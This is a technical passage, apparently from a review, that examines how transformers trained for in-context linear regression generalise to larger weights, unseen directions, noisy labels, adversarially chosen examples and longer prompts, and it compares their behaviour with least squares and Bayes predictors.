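where the vector a depends only on the layer's parameters and the number of examples. Heads whose scores favour large products attend to the query itself, and heads with the opposite sign attend to the most extreme number in the prompt. The examples affect b, but the part that grows with x does not contain the slope of the line. After final normalisation, which removes the overall size, only the fixed direction a remains in the limit. This would explain why predictions for distant queries settle at values specific to the model.

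As an account of the failures on large weights, attention narrowing is less convincing. The paper's own interventions count against it:

- Dividing the scores of a trained model by a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention out, leaves the error at c = 10 at about 30. Making the attention completely uniform raises it to 41 and ruins the predictions on ordinary prompts as well.
- Models trained from the start with a higher temperature, or with alternatives to softmax, fail at much the same factors. Their errors at c = 10 range from 28 to 38.
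- One of these alternatives is linear attention, which has no softmax to concentrate the weights. Its error is 0.03 at c = 2 and 29.7 at c = 10, almost the same as the original model's.

Unlike a single linear-attention layer, a deep network with linear attention is not linear in the labels, because its later layers compare vectors that already contain labels and it has other nonlinear parts.

A network with only two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks learns to fit lines but has an error of 39 at c = 10. A network that averages an encoding of each example, without attention or final normalisation, has an error of 42. No single component that the paper removes is therefore necessary for the failure. All the failing models are flexible functions trained on a limited range of labels, which may be enough to explain it. In a 10-dimensional nonlinear test in the same paper, performance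 declines similarly as the labels grow.

### Training on a wider range

The obvious remedy for a model that fails on labels larger than those it saw in training is to train it on larger labels. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained models on weights and inputs drawn from wider ranges, and tested every model on inputs between −1 and 1. The last column below gives the mean squared label in training, calculated from each prior.

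| Training range | Error at c = 1 | Error at c = 5 | Error at c = 10 | Mean squared training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 | 0.44 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 | 78 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 1,144 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 | 11 million |

Moderately widening the training range lets the model handle larger weights but makes it less accurate on the original lines. The model trained between −10 and 10 stays usable up to c = 10, but its typical error on the original lines is 0.36, more than half the size of a typical label. Naim and colleagues found the same tradeoff with other priors and call it a dilemma between precision and generality.

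The last column suggests why models trained on wider ranges are less precise. Their errors at c = 1, divided by the mean squared training label, are between 0.0001 and 0.0002 for all three wider ranges. Squared error measures absolute error, so a model trained on labels in the thousands gains almost nothing from fitting small labels accurately. Naim and colleagues also checked whether the wider model had seen too few small values. They trained a narrow model for 100,000 steps and a wide one for 500,000, so that both saw about as many points between −1 and 1, and the results were similar. A loss that measured errors relative to the labels might ease the dilemma, but neither paper tests one.

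Azizian and Hasan instead widen the prior by giving it heavier tails while keeping its variance fixed. They trained transformers on noisy linear regression with 64 examples and weights drawn from Student's t-distributions with parameter ν. A smaller ν gives heavier tails, making extreme weights more common, and an infinite ν gives the normal distribution. In one dimension with ν = 3, about one draw in 300 lies more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with one in 1.7 million for a normal prior. Training therefore includes much larger weights without increasing the typical size of the labels.

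They then drew test weights from a normal distribution with its mean shifted away from zero. When training used new weights at every step, the normal prior gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the heavy-tailed priors did better for large ones. Part of the normal prior's advantage near zero comes from the test weights also being normally distributed.

Heavy tails also require more training functions. With few distinct weight vectors, the advantage at large shifts disappeared, as Azizian and Hasan had predicted from theory. Their bound on the gap between training error and error on new functions shrinks with the square root of the number of training functions. For very small failure probabilities δ, it also contains a factor of δ^(−1/q), where q is the number of finite moments of the prior. If δ is 1 in 10,000, this factor is 100 for ν = 3, where q = 2, and about 3 for ν = 10, where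 q = 9. Intuitively, a small sample from a heavy-tailed prior may contain one or two very large vectors or none, and the model learns something different in each case.

These experiments support using a heavier-tailed prior when large weights are likely, but they do not separate two possible reasons. Changing the prior changes both the Bayes predictor and the range of examples on which the network can learn to approximate it. The change in range is probably more important, because even the normal prior shrinks large weights only slightly when labels are noisy and there are more examples than dimensions.

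### Making the prediction follow the labels

Rescaling each prompt is meant to handle weight vectors of unusual size without changing the training prior. This method divides the labels by a measure of their size, then multiplies the model's prediction by the same amount. Naim, Bolte and Asher report that it improves predictions when the factor c is large but worsens them when c is small. At c = 1, the error rises from 0.000009 to 0.10.

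If the labels are normalised by a measure of size proportional to them, the whole procedure is scale equivariant, so its error must grow as 0.10c². The error is 0.9 at c = 3, worse than the ordinary transformer's 0.62, and 10 at c = 10, better than the transformer's 27. At every c, it is about 0.23 of the error from predicting zero. Normalising the labels removes the relative error's dependence on scale, but the fit is still poor, so labels outside their usual range cannot be the model's only difficulty.

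A hybrid model from the same paper avoids both problems. Its transformer receives only the inputs and maps each to 16 features. A ridge regression formula built into the architecture then fits the labels using these features and a constant, so the prediction is linear in the labels regardless of what the transformer has learned. The hybrid's error is 0.0007 at c = 1 and 0.08 at c = 10, a nearly constant share of the zero error. On ordinary prompts, however, the standard transformer is about 80 times more accurate. The hybrid's robustness comes from the ridge formula, which the designer had to choose in advance. An in-context regressor is supposed to learn its fitting procedure from the training problems.

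## Directions missing from the training data

A model that fails on large weights can be trained on larger ones, but rescaling can't add a direction of weight space or input space that the training data leave out, because the component in that direction stays zero. Garg and colleagues' transformer, trained on inputs spanning all 20 dimensions, did well on test inputs that spanned only 10 of them. In *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) ran the reverse test, training on 10 dimensions and testing on the others. Their models failed, which is good evidence against least squares, but only some of this evidence also counts against Bayesian inference.

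### Training on half of the space

Hill and colleagues keep the usual configuration of 20 dimensions, 40 noiseless examples and a 12-layer transformer trained for 500,000 steps. They pick a random 10-dimensional subspace A and call the 10 dimensions perpendicular to it B. One set of experiments restricts only the training inputs to A, and the other restricts only the training weight vectors to A. They make the restricted vectors by drawing standard normal vectors and removing the B part. The test prompts use vectors from A, from B, or from the whole space.

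The transformers did well on vectors from A and much worse on the other two kinds. The results were nearly identical for inputs and weights. Models trained on 5 or 15 dimensions of weights also failed outside those dimensions, and training for up to three times as long made no appreciable difference.

To see how the failure sets in, Hill and colleagues blended the two parts of each input:

$$x = t\,(P_A x) + (1-t)\,(P_B x)$$

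where P_A and P_B project onto the two subspaces. At t = 1 the inputs look like training inputs, and at t = 0 they lie entirely in the missing directions. The error rose gradually as t fell. A halfway blend also halves the average squared length of the inputs, so a small part of the rise may come from the change of scale. At t = 0 the length is back to normal, so scale can't explain the failure there.

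Hill and colleagues tested whether the network ignores the missing directions and runs least squares on what remains. They projected each input onto A, left the labels unchanged, and fitted least squares to the result. For restricted inputs, the transformer's errors differed both from this baseline's and from those of least squares on the full inputs.

They also report that on training-like prompts, once the examples outnumber the dimensions, the error of least squares is several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's. They conclude that transformers don't emulate least squares even on these prompts. The comparison is harsh because noiseless least squares has no error beyond rounding, so any approximation looks poor beside it. An error that is tiny relative to the labels still means that the network computes something close to a linear fit on familiar prompts. The tests on missing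 directions are better evidence of how the transformer differs from least squares.

### What a Bayes predictor would do

A Bayes predictor trained on restricted weights would fail these tests as well. It puts all its probability on weight vectors in A, so it explains every label with the A part of the inputs. If the true weights also have a part w_B in the missing directions, that part acts as label noise of variance ‖w_B‖². With k examples the expected squared error, as a share of the dimension, is

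$$\frac{\|w_B\|^2}{20}\left(1+\frac{10}{k-11}\right)$$

The 1 accounts for the missing part of the query's label, and the fraction accounts for the error that the apparent noise adds to the predictor's estimates of the 10 weights it can learn. For test weights drawn from the whole space, ‖w_B‖² averages 10, so with 40 examples the error is (10/20)(1 + 10/29), or about 0.67. As the number of examples grows, the error falls toward 0.5.

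The table compares this with other reference predictors at 40 examples.

| Training restriction and test | Always zero | Least squares | Least squares on inputs projected onto A | Bayes predictor for the training prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in A, tested on the whole space | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weights in A, tested on B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Inputs in A, tested on the whole space | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
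| Inputs in A, tested on B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

On weights from B the Bayes predictor does worse than always answering zero, because it reads chance correlations in the labels as evidence about the weights it believes in. (The first two rows assume slightly noisy labels, since the posterior is undefined for exact ones.)

When the training weights are restricted, a large error on the missing directions is evidence that the transformer isn't using least squares, but not that it isn't using Bayesian inference. Hill and colleagues' Bayesian baseline uses a standard normal prior over all 20 dimensions instead of the prior those models trained on. With the training prior, the baseline would also have failed on the missing directions.

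Other results in the same paper fit the Bayesian reading fairly well. On familiar prompts, a model trained on weights from a q-dimensional subspace reaches its lowest error after about q examples, for q = 5, 10 and 15. Ordinary least squares needs 20 because it doesn't use the fact that the weights lie in a subspace, so the transformer has evidently learned which directions the weights occupy. Hill and colleagues also recovered the weights implied by a model's predictions by fitting a linear function to its answers on many queries. The implied weight vector had an average length of 0.35 within the training subspace and 0.04 in the missing directions. Both are far below 3.2, the typical length of a training vector, so I would not rely on the absolute values, but the ratio is about what one would expect if the model had learned to exclude those directions. A model trained with noisy labels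 on the full space performed much like ridge regression on clean labels, as its prior would suggest.

Restricting the training inputs produces measured errors that look the same as when the weights are restricted, but the prior now allows every weight vector. For inputs in new directions, Bayes' rule gives ordinary least squares, which is exact with 20 or more examples. No training prompt contains such an input, so the training loss is the same whether the network follows this formula, ignores the new directions, or does something arbitrary with them.

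Arbitrary behaviour could arise in the first layer, which multiplies each input by a learned matrix. Under plain gradient descent, every update to that matrix is built from training inputs, so its response to the missing directions would stay at its random starting value. The later layers would receive a random signal that was absent from training. Hill and colleagues used AdamW, a variant that rescales each entry's update separately, so the response can drift, though not toward anything useful. Strong weight decay, which shrinks parameters at every step, might erase the random response and leave the model performing least squares on the projected inputs, but the strongest decay they tried would shrink a parameter by only about 0.005 percent over the run.

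### The spectral signature

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of the failure inside the network. At each of the 41 input positions in a prompt, the network produces a final internal vector of 256 numbers, and its prediction is the dot product of that vector with a fixed readout vector. For each prompt, they stacked the 41 final vectors into a matrix and computed its singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the 41 vectors' total size lies along each.

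On training-like prompts, two directions dominate, and they barely change from prompt to prompt. Hill and colleagues call this a spectral signature. On prompts from the missing directions, the size is spread over more directions, and the leading ones change with each prompt.

To turn this into a test, they pooled 20 training-like prompts to get two reference directions, then measured how closely the first two directions of any other prompt align with them, which gives two numbers per prompt. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to these numbers for training-like prompts and drew the region that should contain 95 percent of them. For a model trained on restricted inputs, 94 percent of new training-like prompts fell inside the region, but only 19 percent of prompts from B did. For a model trained on the whole space, the figures were 91 and 93 percent, as expected if the signature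 reflects what the model trained on rather than a peculiarity of the subspace.

The two directions also account for most of the prediction. Keeping only the part of the final vectors along them changes the restricted model's predictions by a mean square of 0.195, about 2 percent of the mean squared label. The first two directions account for roughly 90 percent of the readout vector's squared length on training-like prompts, compared with 35 percent on prompts from B.

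Hill and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation between a strong signature and low error across prompts, but they computed it on familiar and unfamiliar prompts pooled together. Familiar prompts have a strong signature and low error, while unfamiliar prompts have neither, so a correlation would appear even if the signature were unrelated to error within each group. They also didn't alter the signature to test whether the error changes. The signature could be a by-product of success, since a network that computes a good prediction has to represent it in a form the readout can use. The signature may still be useful as a warning that a prompt is unfamiliar, but it doesn't explain why the model fails on such prompts.

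### When training on parts covers the whole

Training on more varied data sometimes reduces a model's errors on prompts that the data still don't cover. Hill and colleagues found that a model trained on inputs at one, two and three times the usual size made much smaller errors at other sizes. Kwon and colleagues work out when more varied data helps with missing directions. Their proofs cover only a single layer of linear attention, but they also run experiments on a small GPT-2-style transformer.

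Suppose the training weights come from a normal distribution on an r-dimensional subspace. The test weights come from another r-dimensional subspace, tilted away from the first by an angle θ in every direction. With standard normal inputs and very long prompts, the layer's estimate is the true weight vector projected onto the training subspace. Its expected squared error is

$$r\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$$

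where σ² is the variance of the label noise. At θ = 0 only the noise remains. At 90 degrees the layer does no better than always answering zero, however many examples the prompt contains. If the tilt differs between directions, the first term becomes the sum of the separate sin²θ values.

This formula also describes the Bayes predictor for noisy labels and a prior confined to the subspace, because with enough data that predictor also converges to the nearest allowed weights. For restricted weights, the behavior that Kwon and colleagues present as a lack of robustness is correct inference from a wrong prior.

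Their transformer experiment extends the result beyond linear attention. With 20 dimensions, r = 5 and no label noise, the transformer's error on long prompts matched the formula at each angle tested. The formula thus quantifies the collapse toward the prior, and the match strengthens the Bayesian reading of Hill and colleagues' restricted weights.

Strictly speaking, no direction was missing from the training data, because Kwon and colleagues gave the weights a variance of at least one millionth in every direction to keep the covariance invertible. The exact Bayes predictor for noiseless labels would therefore recover any weight vector from 20 examples, including those at 90 degrees, but the transformer did not. In training, the 15 nearly empty directions change a typical label by about 0.004, while Garg and colleagues' much larger transformer was typically off by about 0.11. A network with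 errors that large can't detect an effect this small, so it behaves as though the labels were noisy and the directions absent.

Kwon and colleagues then train on a mixture in which half the weight vectors come from one 5-dimensional subspace and half from another, perpendicular to the first. Apart from that tiny variance, each training vector lies in only one of the two subspaces. They prove that with long prompts the layer's error falls to the noise level for test subspaces at any angle between the two, and they extend the proof to mixtures of more than two subspaces.

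A linear-attention layer's best parameters depend on the regression weights only through their average squares and products, so training on the two subspaces is equivalent to training on one normal distribution over the 10-dimensional space they span. The layer projects onto that span and cannot represent that no training weights lay between the subspaces.

A deep transformer could represent a predictor that uses the fact that the training weights lie in one of two subspaces, which would often let it identify the weights from fewer examples. With slightly noisy labels, a Bayes predictor would use this fact. Given weights at 45 degrees to both subspaces, it would settle on one subspace and miss the half of the weights' squared length that lies in the other. The trained transformer's error instead came close to zero at every angle. It extrapolated to weights that almost never occur under the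 prior, which departs from what the prior implies.

The layer needs long prompts to reach a low error. For two noiseless subspaces of dimension 5, Kwon and colleagues' bound guarantees an error below 5 percent of the zero predictor's once training prompts have more than 209 examples and test prompts are at least as long. The transformer needed fewer examples than the bound requires.

Kwon and colleagues also trained transformers on multiples of a single cosine function, and error grew as the test functions became less like it. When each training function was a multiple of one of three different cosines, the models had low error on sums of the three. The same happened with Hermite polynomials, a family suited to normally distributed inputs. These results are experimental, and in the tests on sums, every test function was a combination of functions the model had trained on.

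### Rare directions and the cost of variety

A direction needn't be absent to cause trouble. For a linear-attention layer with standard normal inputs, noiseless labels and training prompts of n examples, the optimum that Kwon and colleagues use implies that long test prompts recover this fraction of the weight in a given principal direction of the prior:

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac1n+\frac{M}{n\,s}}$$

Here s is the variance of the training weights in that direction, and M is the total variance over all directions. With M = 20 and n = 40 examples per training prompt, a direction with s = 1 keeps 66 percent of its weight and one with s = 0.1 keeps 17 percent. Raising n to 4,000 would increase the 17 percent to 95 percent, but a direction absent from training keeps nothing at either length. In the limit of long training prompts, the result depends only on whether the direction lies in the span of the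 training weights.

The formula also shows that training on more directions can make the layer less accurate on the ones it already covered. If the test weights use only 10 directions, a layer trained on those 10 with unit variance keeps 78 percent of each weight. Adding the other 10 directions to the training data lowers this to 66 percent, because the layer estimates everything with one fixed matrix and the extra variety makes its estimates noisier.

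Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, give a much more general account of this tradeoff. They derive an exact expression for the error of linear attention in high dimensions, given any training and test covariances of the regression weights. From this they obtain a measure of alignment, meaning how much of what the layer learned about the training weights is useful for the test weights. More varied training tasks can lower or raise the test error depending on this alignment. They find that the measure also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers, which the derivation doesn't cover.

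Letey and colleagues also show that the best training distribution is not always the test distribution. With unlimited training tasks and equal prompt lengths, training on the test distribution would always be best, because no other setting of the same layer can have a lower average error on a distribution than the setting that minimises it. The effect must therefore come from limited training data or a difference in prompt length. It is a reason to be careful with the advice to match the training tasks to the expected use.

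### Several solutions to the same training problem

Cole and colleagues study vector labels of the form A⁻¹x. In this setting, training tasks can cover every direction without uniquely determining the layer's parameters. Their guarantee for new matrices requires a diverse training distribution, meaning that any parameters optimal for it in the limit of long prompts must also be optimal for the test distribution. Their proofs, like the others here, apply to a single layer of linear attention.

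A small example shows what goes wrong without diversity. With standard normal inputs and long prompts, the layer predicts PA⁻¹Qx, where P and Q are matrices fixed in training. The obvious solution sets both to the identity. But if every training matrix is diagonal, P = diag(1, 10) and Q = diag(1, 1/10) work just as well, because diagonal matrices can be multiplied in any order and the factors of 10 cancel. Now test on a matrix that isn't diagonal:

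$$A^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\longrightarrow\quad PA^{-1}Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.1\\10&2\end{pmatrix}$$

One off-diagonal entry is ten times too small and the other ten times too large. The training loss is zero for both solutions, so we can't use it to tell which one we have. Cole and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a single change of coordinates makes all the training matrices diagonal but not all the test matrices, under some mild further conditions.

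The training distribution is diverse enough to rule out this failure if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that its support contains the test distribution's support. The second is that the only matrices that commute with every product A₁A₂⁻¹ of training matrices are multiples of the identity. Under the second condition, P and Q can differ from the obvious solution only by factors that cancel, so the layer works for any new matrix, including ones far outside the training support. This condition is more useful because it doesn't require knowing the test distribution in advance.

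Cole and colleagues contrast this with labels that are single numbers, where they say diversity depends only on the number of samples. The contrast holds when the training weights span the whole space, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. It fails when the weights all lie in a smaller subspace, because Kwon and colleagues' result shows that no number of samples makes up for the missing directions.

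### From a patch of the sphere to all of it

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, found that deep transformers can fail on missing directions even when the training directions span the space, which the span rule alone would not predict. They used weight vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, which form the surface of a sphere. Training vectors came from a cap, the set of all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed vector called the pole. At φ = 180 degrees, the cap is the whole sphere. They trained twelve 10-layer transformers, one for every 15 degrees of φ, on prompts of up to 50 examples, then tested each on vectors from narrow bands at different angles from the pole.

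Even the smallest cap spans all 10 dimensions, yet models trained on caps narrower than about 120 degrees did well only inside the cap. With wider caps, the error was low and nearly the same everywhere, including at the opposite pole. Label noise of variance 0.25 raised the threshold to about 135 degrees. Even below the threshold, models trained on caps of at least 45 degrees did better outside the cap than a Bayes predictor would.

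The next table gives a sense of how well the wide-cap models perform. Its last column shows the squared error near the opposite pole from predicting with the nearest vector in the cap. A Bayes predictor that assumes slightly noisy labels would have this error. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Cap angle φ | Share of the sphere inside the cap, 10 dimensions | Error of the nearest allowed vector |
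|---|---|---|
| 60° | 6% | 2.9 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.9 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.93 |
| 135° | 99% | 0.53 |

The middle column shows a limit of the result. In 10 dimensions most of a sphere lies close to its equator, so a model trained on a 120-degree cap has to fill in only 6 percent of the sphere. But a Bayes predictor does badly in that 6 percent, and the transformers do not. The experiment with noisy labels is the clearest evidence, because noise gives every prompt a well-defined posterior. With a cap of 135 degrees and 49 examples, the Bayes predictor's error near the far pole would be close to 0.5 above the noise. The figure for least squares is about 0.07, so a model that performs about equally well at every angle can't be following that posterior.

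Goddard and colleagues found that the change from specialising to generalising happens at about 120 degrees in 3 dimensions too, where such a cap covers only 75 percent of the sphere. This counts against the explanation that models trained on wide caps generalise because specialising to most of a sphere, such as 94 percent, hardly lowers the training loss. The angle was also about the same for models with 2, 3 and 10 layers. Goddard and colleagues have no theory of why the change happens at this angle.

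With few examples, the specialised models beat least squares inside their own cap, because their training narrows the range of likely weights. For the narrowest cap, 15 degrees, this specialisation became a disadvantage on long prompts, where least squares did better. A network trained on a 45-degree cap first learned a cruder solution that used only the part of each input along the pole, and used the other directions only later. The general models perform much like least squares, apart from a small error that remains after 10 examples.

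Models trained on caps of about 45 degrees or more also handled weight vectors shorter than 1, although every training vector had length exactly 1. The models could have relied on this fixed length, but apparently not in a way that hurt their predictions on shorter vectors.

### How many tasks, and which kind

All this assumes a large supply of distinct weight vectors. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying both the number of training vectors, from 4 to 2,048, and the cap angle. Models trained on few vectors did badly on all but those vectors. Models trained on many vectors from a narrow cap did well on new vectors inside the cap but badly outside it, while those trained on many vectors from a wide cap did well on the whole sphere. The number of vectors needed for this last result depended on the cap angle, and so on how different the vectors were. Models did particularly badly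 with few vectors from a wide cap, presumably because the vectors lay too far apart.

Similar changes appeared for other kinds of label. When the label recorded only whether w·x was positive, the change came at about 135 degrees. Goddard and colleagues also used small neural networks as the target functions, each with three inputs, three hidden units and 12 parameters. For these networks, the change came at about 135 degrees when each layer's parameters lay on their own sphere, and at about 60 degrees when all 12 parameters lay on a single sphere.

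I give the 60-degree figure less weight. The output weights are tiny near the poles of that shared sphere, so the labels there are small and easy to predict. Different parameter vectors can also define the same function. Reordering the three hidden units gives six parameter vectors for a single function, so a vector outside the training cap may define the same function as one inside it. This can't happen with linear functions, because each weight vector defines a different function.

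Goddard and colleagues suggest that Hill and colleagues' models failed because the test weights were perpendicular to the training weights, and so had no similarity to them by the natural measure, the inner product. The span of the training weights seems a better explanation. Weights drawn from a cap together cover every direction, at least slightly, but weights drawn from the subspace have no component in half the dimensions. Kwon and colleagues' mixture shows that success depends on whether the training weights together cover the test direction, even if no single one closely resembles the test vector.

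They also drew the inputs from a cap and the weights from the whole sphere. The models again went from specialised to general when the cap reached about 105 degrees, but the transition was much less clean than when the weights were restricted. So a transformer can extend its method to input directions it has not seen if the training inputs cover enough of the sphere. In Hill and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the training inputs had no component along ten of the directions, so the network could not learn from them how to handle those directions.

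## Noisy labels, inconsistent labels and longer prompts

With 20 or more clean examples in 20 dimensions, every linear method that fits the examples exactly finds the true weights. When the labels are noisy, the candidate methods give different predictions. Least squares fits the noise along with the signal, while ridge regression, the Bayes predictor when the training labels are noisy, reduces the effect of the noise. A transformer trained on clean labels has not been trained to make this correction. If it applies the rule it learned in training to noisy prompts, it should make the same errors as least squares, which follow a distinctive pattern.

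### Where least squares does worst

Suppose each label carries independent noise of variance σ², and the prompt has at least as many examples as dimensions. Least squares then misses the true weights by

$$\hat w-w=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb E\,\|\hat w-w\|^2=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{1}{s_j}$$

where ε lists the noise in the labels and s_j is the sum of squares of the example inputs along their j-th principal direction. If the inputs hardly vary along some direction, its s_j is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the noise. A prompt with barely more examples than dimensions nearly always has such a direction. For standard normal inputs the sum averages d/(n − d − 1), so the expected squared error on a new noisy label is

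$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{d}{n-d-1}\right)\qquad\text{for } n>d+1$$

In 20 dimensions with unit noise, the average squared error is 11 with 23 examples and about 2.05 with 40. With 19, 20 or 21 examples the average is infinite, because in rare prompts the inputs barely vary along some direction, which produces enormous errors. With fewer than 19 examples, the minimum-norm fit also has error from the directions that the examples leave undetermined.

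The table gives expected errors at unit noise, including the noise in the test label. Always predicting zero gives an error of 21. The ridge values are approximations from random matrix theory.

| Examples | Least squares | Ridge, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| 15 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| 18 | 21 | 6.2 |
| 20 | infinite | 5.2 |
| 23 | 11 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 2.05 | 1.95 |

The least-squares error falls, climbs to a peak and falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (d'Ascoli and Sagun, 2020) attributes the peak in linear regression solely to overfitting the noise in the labels. Ridge regression has no peak here because its penalty replaces each term 1/s_j with 1/(s_j + 1). The new term cannot exceed 1, which is the variance of that weight under the prior. *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double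 Descent* (2023) also notes, in its review of earlier work, that optimally regularised regression does not show double descent.

### A noise-free model on noisy prompts

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer on noise-free labels, then tested it on prompts whose example labels had added noise of variance 1. The transformer's error closely tracked that of least squares except near 20 examples, and its error curve also showed double descent.

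This peak in error is better evidence for a least-squares rule than a low error would be. Many sensible methods have low errors on easy prompts, but few get worse as examples accumulate and then recover once the number of examples passes the dimension. If unfamiliar labels just made the network's predictions erratic, there would be no particular reason for its error to peak around 20 examples. The result also fits a Bayesian account, because the Bayes predictor's small-noise limit is least squares too. The experiment is therefore evidence against erratic failure, but it doesn't distinguish between a Bayesian and an algorithmic explanation. It also compares only average errors, not individual predictions.

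Garg and colleagues point out that suitably regularised least squares would be optimal for noisy labels, but that a model trained on clean data can't be expected to have learned it. Larger models don't learn it either. In their experiments, performance on noisy prompts almost stopped improving at 1.2 million parameters, with error close to that of least squares, but performance on skewed inputs kept improving with model size.

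In a later test, *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024) did not find the peak. They used the same architecture and dimension and also found errors close to those of least squares below 20 examples. Near 20, however, they report that least squares made large errors while the transformer kept improving. A transformer's peak should certainly be lower than the infinite one in the table. Even on clean prompts with 20 examples, the network of Garg and colleagues has a normalised error of 0.02, which suggests that it doesn't fully amplify the weakest directions. A ridge penalty of a few hundredths would cause a similar error and keep the peak finite. This can explain why the peak would be lower, but not why it would be missing. Cheng and colleagues describe a dataset of 10,000 prompts. If they trained on only those, they used a tenth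 of the 100,000 distinct prompts with which Garg and colleagues got non-trivial in-context learning, so the two groups may have tested rather different networks.

### Training with noise

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on labels with added noise, whose standard deviation ranged from 0.2 to 1. When the test noise exceeded 0.5, these models did significantly better than models trained with little or no noise. On clean or nearly clean prompts, the larger noise-trained models did about as well as the others, but the smallest one lost accuracy.

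Ridge regression predicts this asymmetry. With 40 clean examples, an unnecessary penalty of 1 produces a normalised error of only about 0.004. With 23 noisy examples, omitting the penalty raises the error from about 4 to 11. If the noise level of the test labels is unknown, training with some noise therefore does little harm, provided the network is large enough.

### Other kinds of noise

Cheng and colleagues tested six kinds of label noise and estimated how large the noise parameter σ could get before it noticeably harmed the model's predictions. The thresholds were 0.45 for normal noise, 1.10 for uniform, 0.39 for exponential, 0.43 for Poisson, 0.23 for multiplicative noise (which changes each label by a random percentage), and 0.22 for "salt and pepper" noise (which moves a few labels to one of two extreme values).

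These thresholds are not directly comparable. A typical label has size 4.5, so multiplicative noise with σ = 0.23 shifts labels by about 1, more than twice the shift at the normal threshold. Cheng and colleagues report that under multiplicative noise the transformer did worse than always answering zero, and they suspect poor generalisation to unusual noise. But at σ = 1 with 40 examples, least squares also does slightly worse, with an expected error of about 21 on clean query labels, compared with 20 for always answering zero. Cheng and colleagues also class exponential and Poisson noise as symmetric, although both are skewed and raise the labels on average. A function through the origin cannot fit this offset, so the offset acts as extra noise.

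The gap between uniform and normal noise is harder to explain. Independent zero-mean noise affects the expected error of least squares only through its variance, so a linear rule should tolerate both kinds equally. Either the transformer responds nonlinearly to the labels or the thresholds are imprecise.

To test the effect of outliers, Cheng and colleagues corrupted between 1 and 16 labels per prompt with Poisson noise of magnitude 0.1 to 100. The transformer beat least squares and the other baselines, by a wider margin as the outliers grew. A limit on the size of its outputs would give the same result, and nothing in its clean training data would have taught it to detect bad labels. If the Poisson noise has variance σ², as in their main tests, a magnitude of 100 adds about 10,000 to a label. With 40 examples, one such label typically moves the least-squares prediction by about 1,600. Predictions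 from in-context regressors trained on lines stay far below such values because they level off near the largest common training labels.

None of the six distributions has heavy tails in the strict sense of infinite variance, so these tests don't show how the model handles labels that are mostly accurate but occasionally wrong by any amount. Training is the natural place to introduce such cases. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024) replaces half or nine tenths of the training examples with dummy vectors, which lets a model learn to ignore them. Because this changes the prior, it doesn't test a model outside it.

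### Examples chosen to mislead

Random noise is mild compared with examples altered on purpose to steer the prediction. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) uses such examples to compare algorithms. If two predictors follow the same rule, a prompt that misleads one should mislead the other in the same way.

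The experiments used 20 dimensions and 40 clean examples per training prompt. On prompts that misled a transformer, least squares often made a very different prediction. On prompts that misled least squares, some transformers made similar predictions and others did not. The predictions of transformers and least squares differed more as the false target moved further from the correct answer. Prompts that moved a single linear-attention layer's prediction exactly to a target increased deep transformers' errors but did not move their predictions to that target.

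Misleading prompts transferred well between transformers with 3 or 6 layers trained from different random seeds, but poorly between larger ones, even though all of them did similarly well on ordinary prompts. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large models with the same architecture and training recipe may implement different algorithms, but acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish different algorithms from different parameterisations of one algorithm.

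These results are consistent with the noise experiment, because a network can match least squares on nearly every noisy prompt and still depart from its usual behaviour on the prompts that a search for misleading ones is designed to find. They do rule out the strong claim that the transformer is equivalent to least squares. Least squares is also easy to mislead, since it is linear in the labels and a single sufficiently wrong label can move its prediction anywhere. Training on altered examples made the transformers more robust, and training with three altered examples per prompt also made them considerably more robust to seven.

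### Prompts longer than any in training

More examples from the same function as the query should never reduce accuracy on average. The Bayes predictor uses the same formula at every prompt length, and least squares stays exact on clean labels. A drop in accuracy on longer prompts must therefore come from the network.

Zhang and colleagues found such a drop in their GPT-2-style models. The error spiked as soon as the test prompt exceeded the training length, whether the input covariance was fixed or random. The likely cause is the positional encoding, a vector the network adds at each position to mark its place in the sequence. In these models the encodings start as random numbers, and training adjusts a position's encoding only when a prompt reaches that position. Every extra example therefore adds random vectors that the later layers were not trained on. The spike seemed smaller for inputs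 with higher variance, which fits this explanation, since larger inputs make the added vector a smaller part of the total.

*In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) reports that removing the positional encodings largely fixes the problem for both dense and sparse linear functions, with virtually no change at training lengths. It relates this result to earlier work on the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on earlier ones and so already gives the network some information about order. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (2025) reports that a trainable encoding widens the gap between training and test error at every prompt length tested.

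Positional encodings only partly explain why models do worse at unfamiliar prompt lengths. In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), models trained on prompts of at most 44 examples predicted better on longer ones without positional encodings. But when models were trained only on prompts of more than 45 examples, their performance degraded on prompts with fewer than 20, even without the encodings. Short prompts leave more of the function undetermined, so good predictions depend more on the prior, and training on long prompts gives a network little practice at using it.

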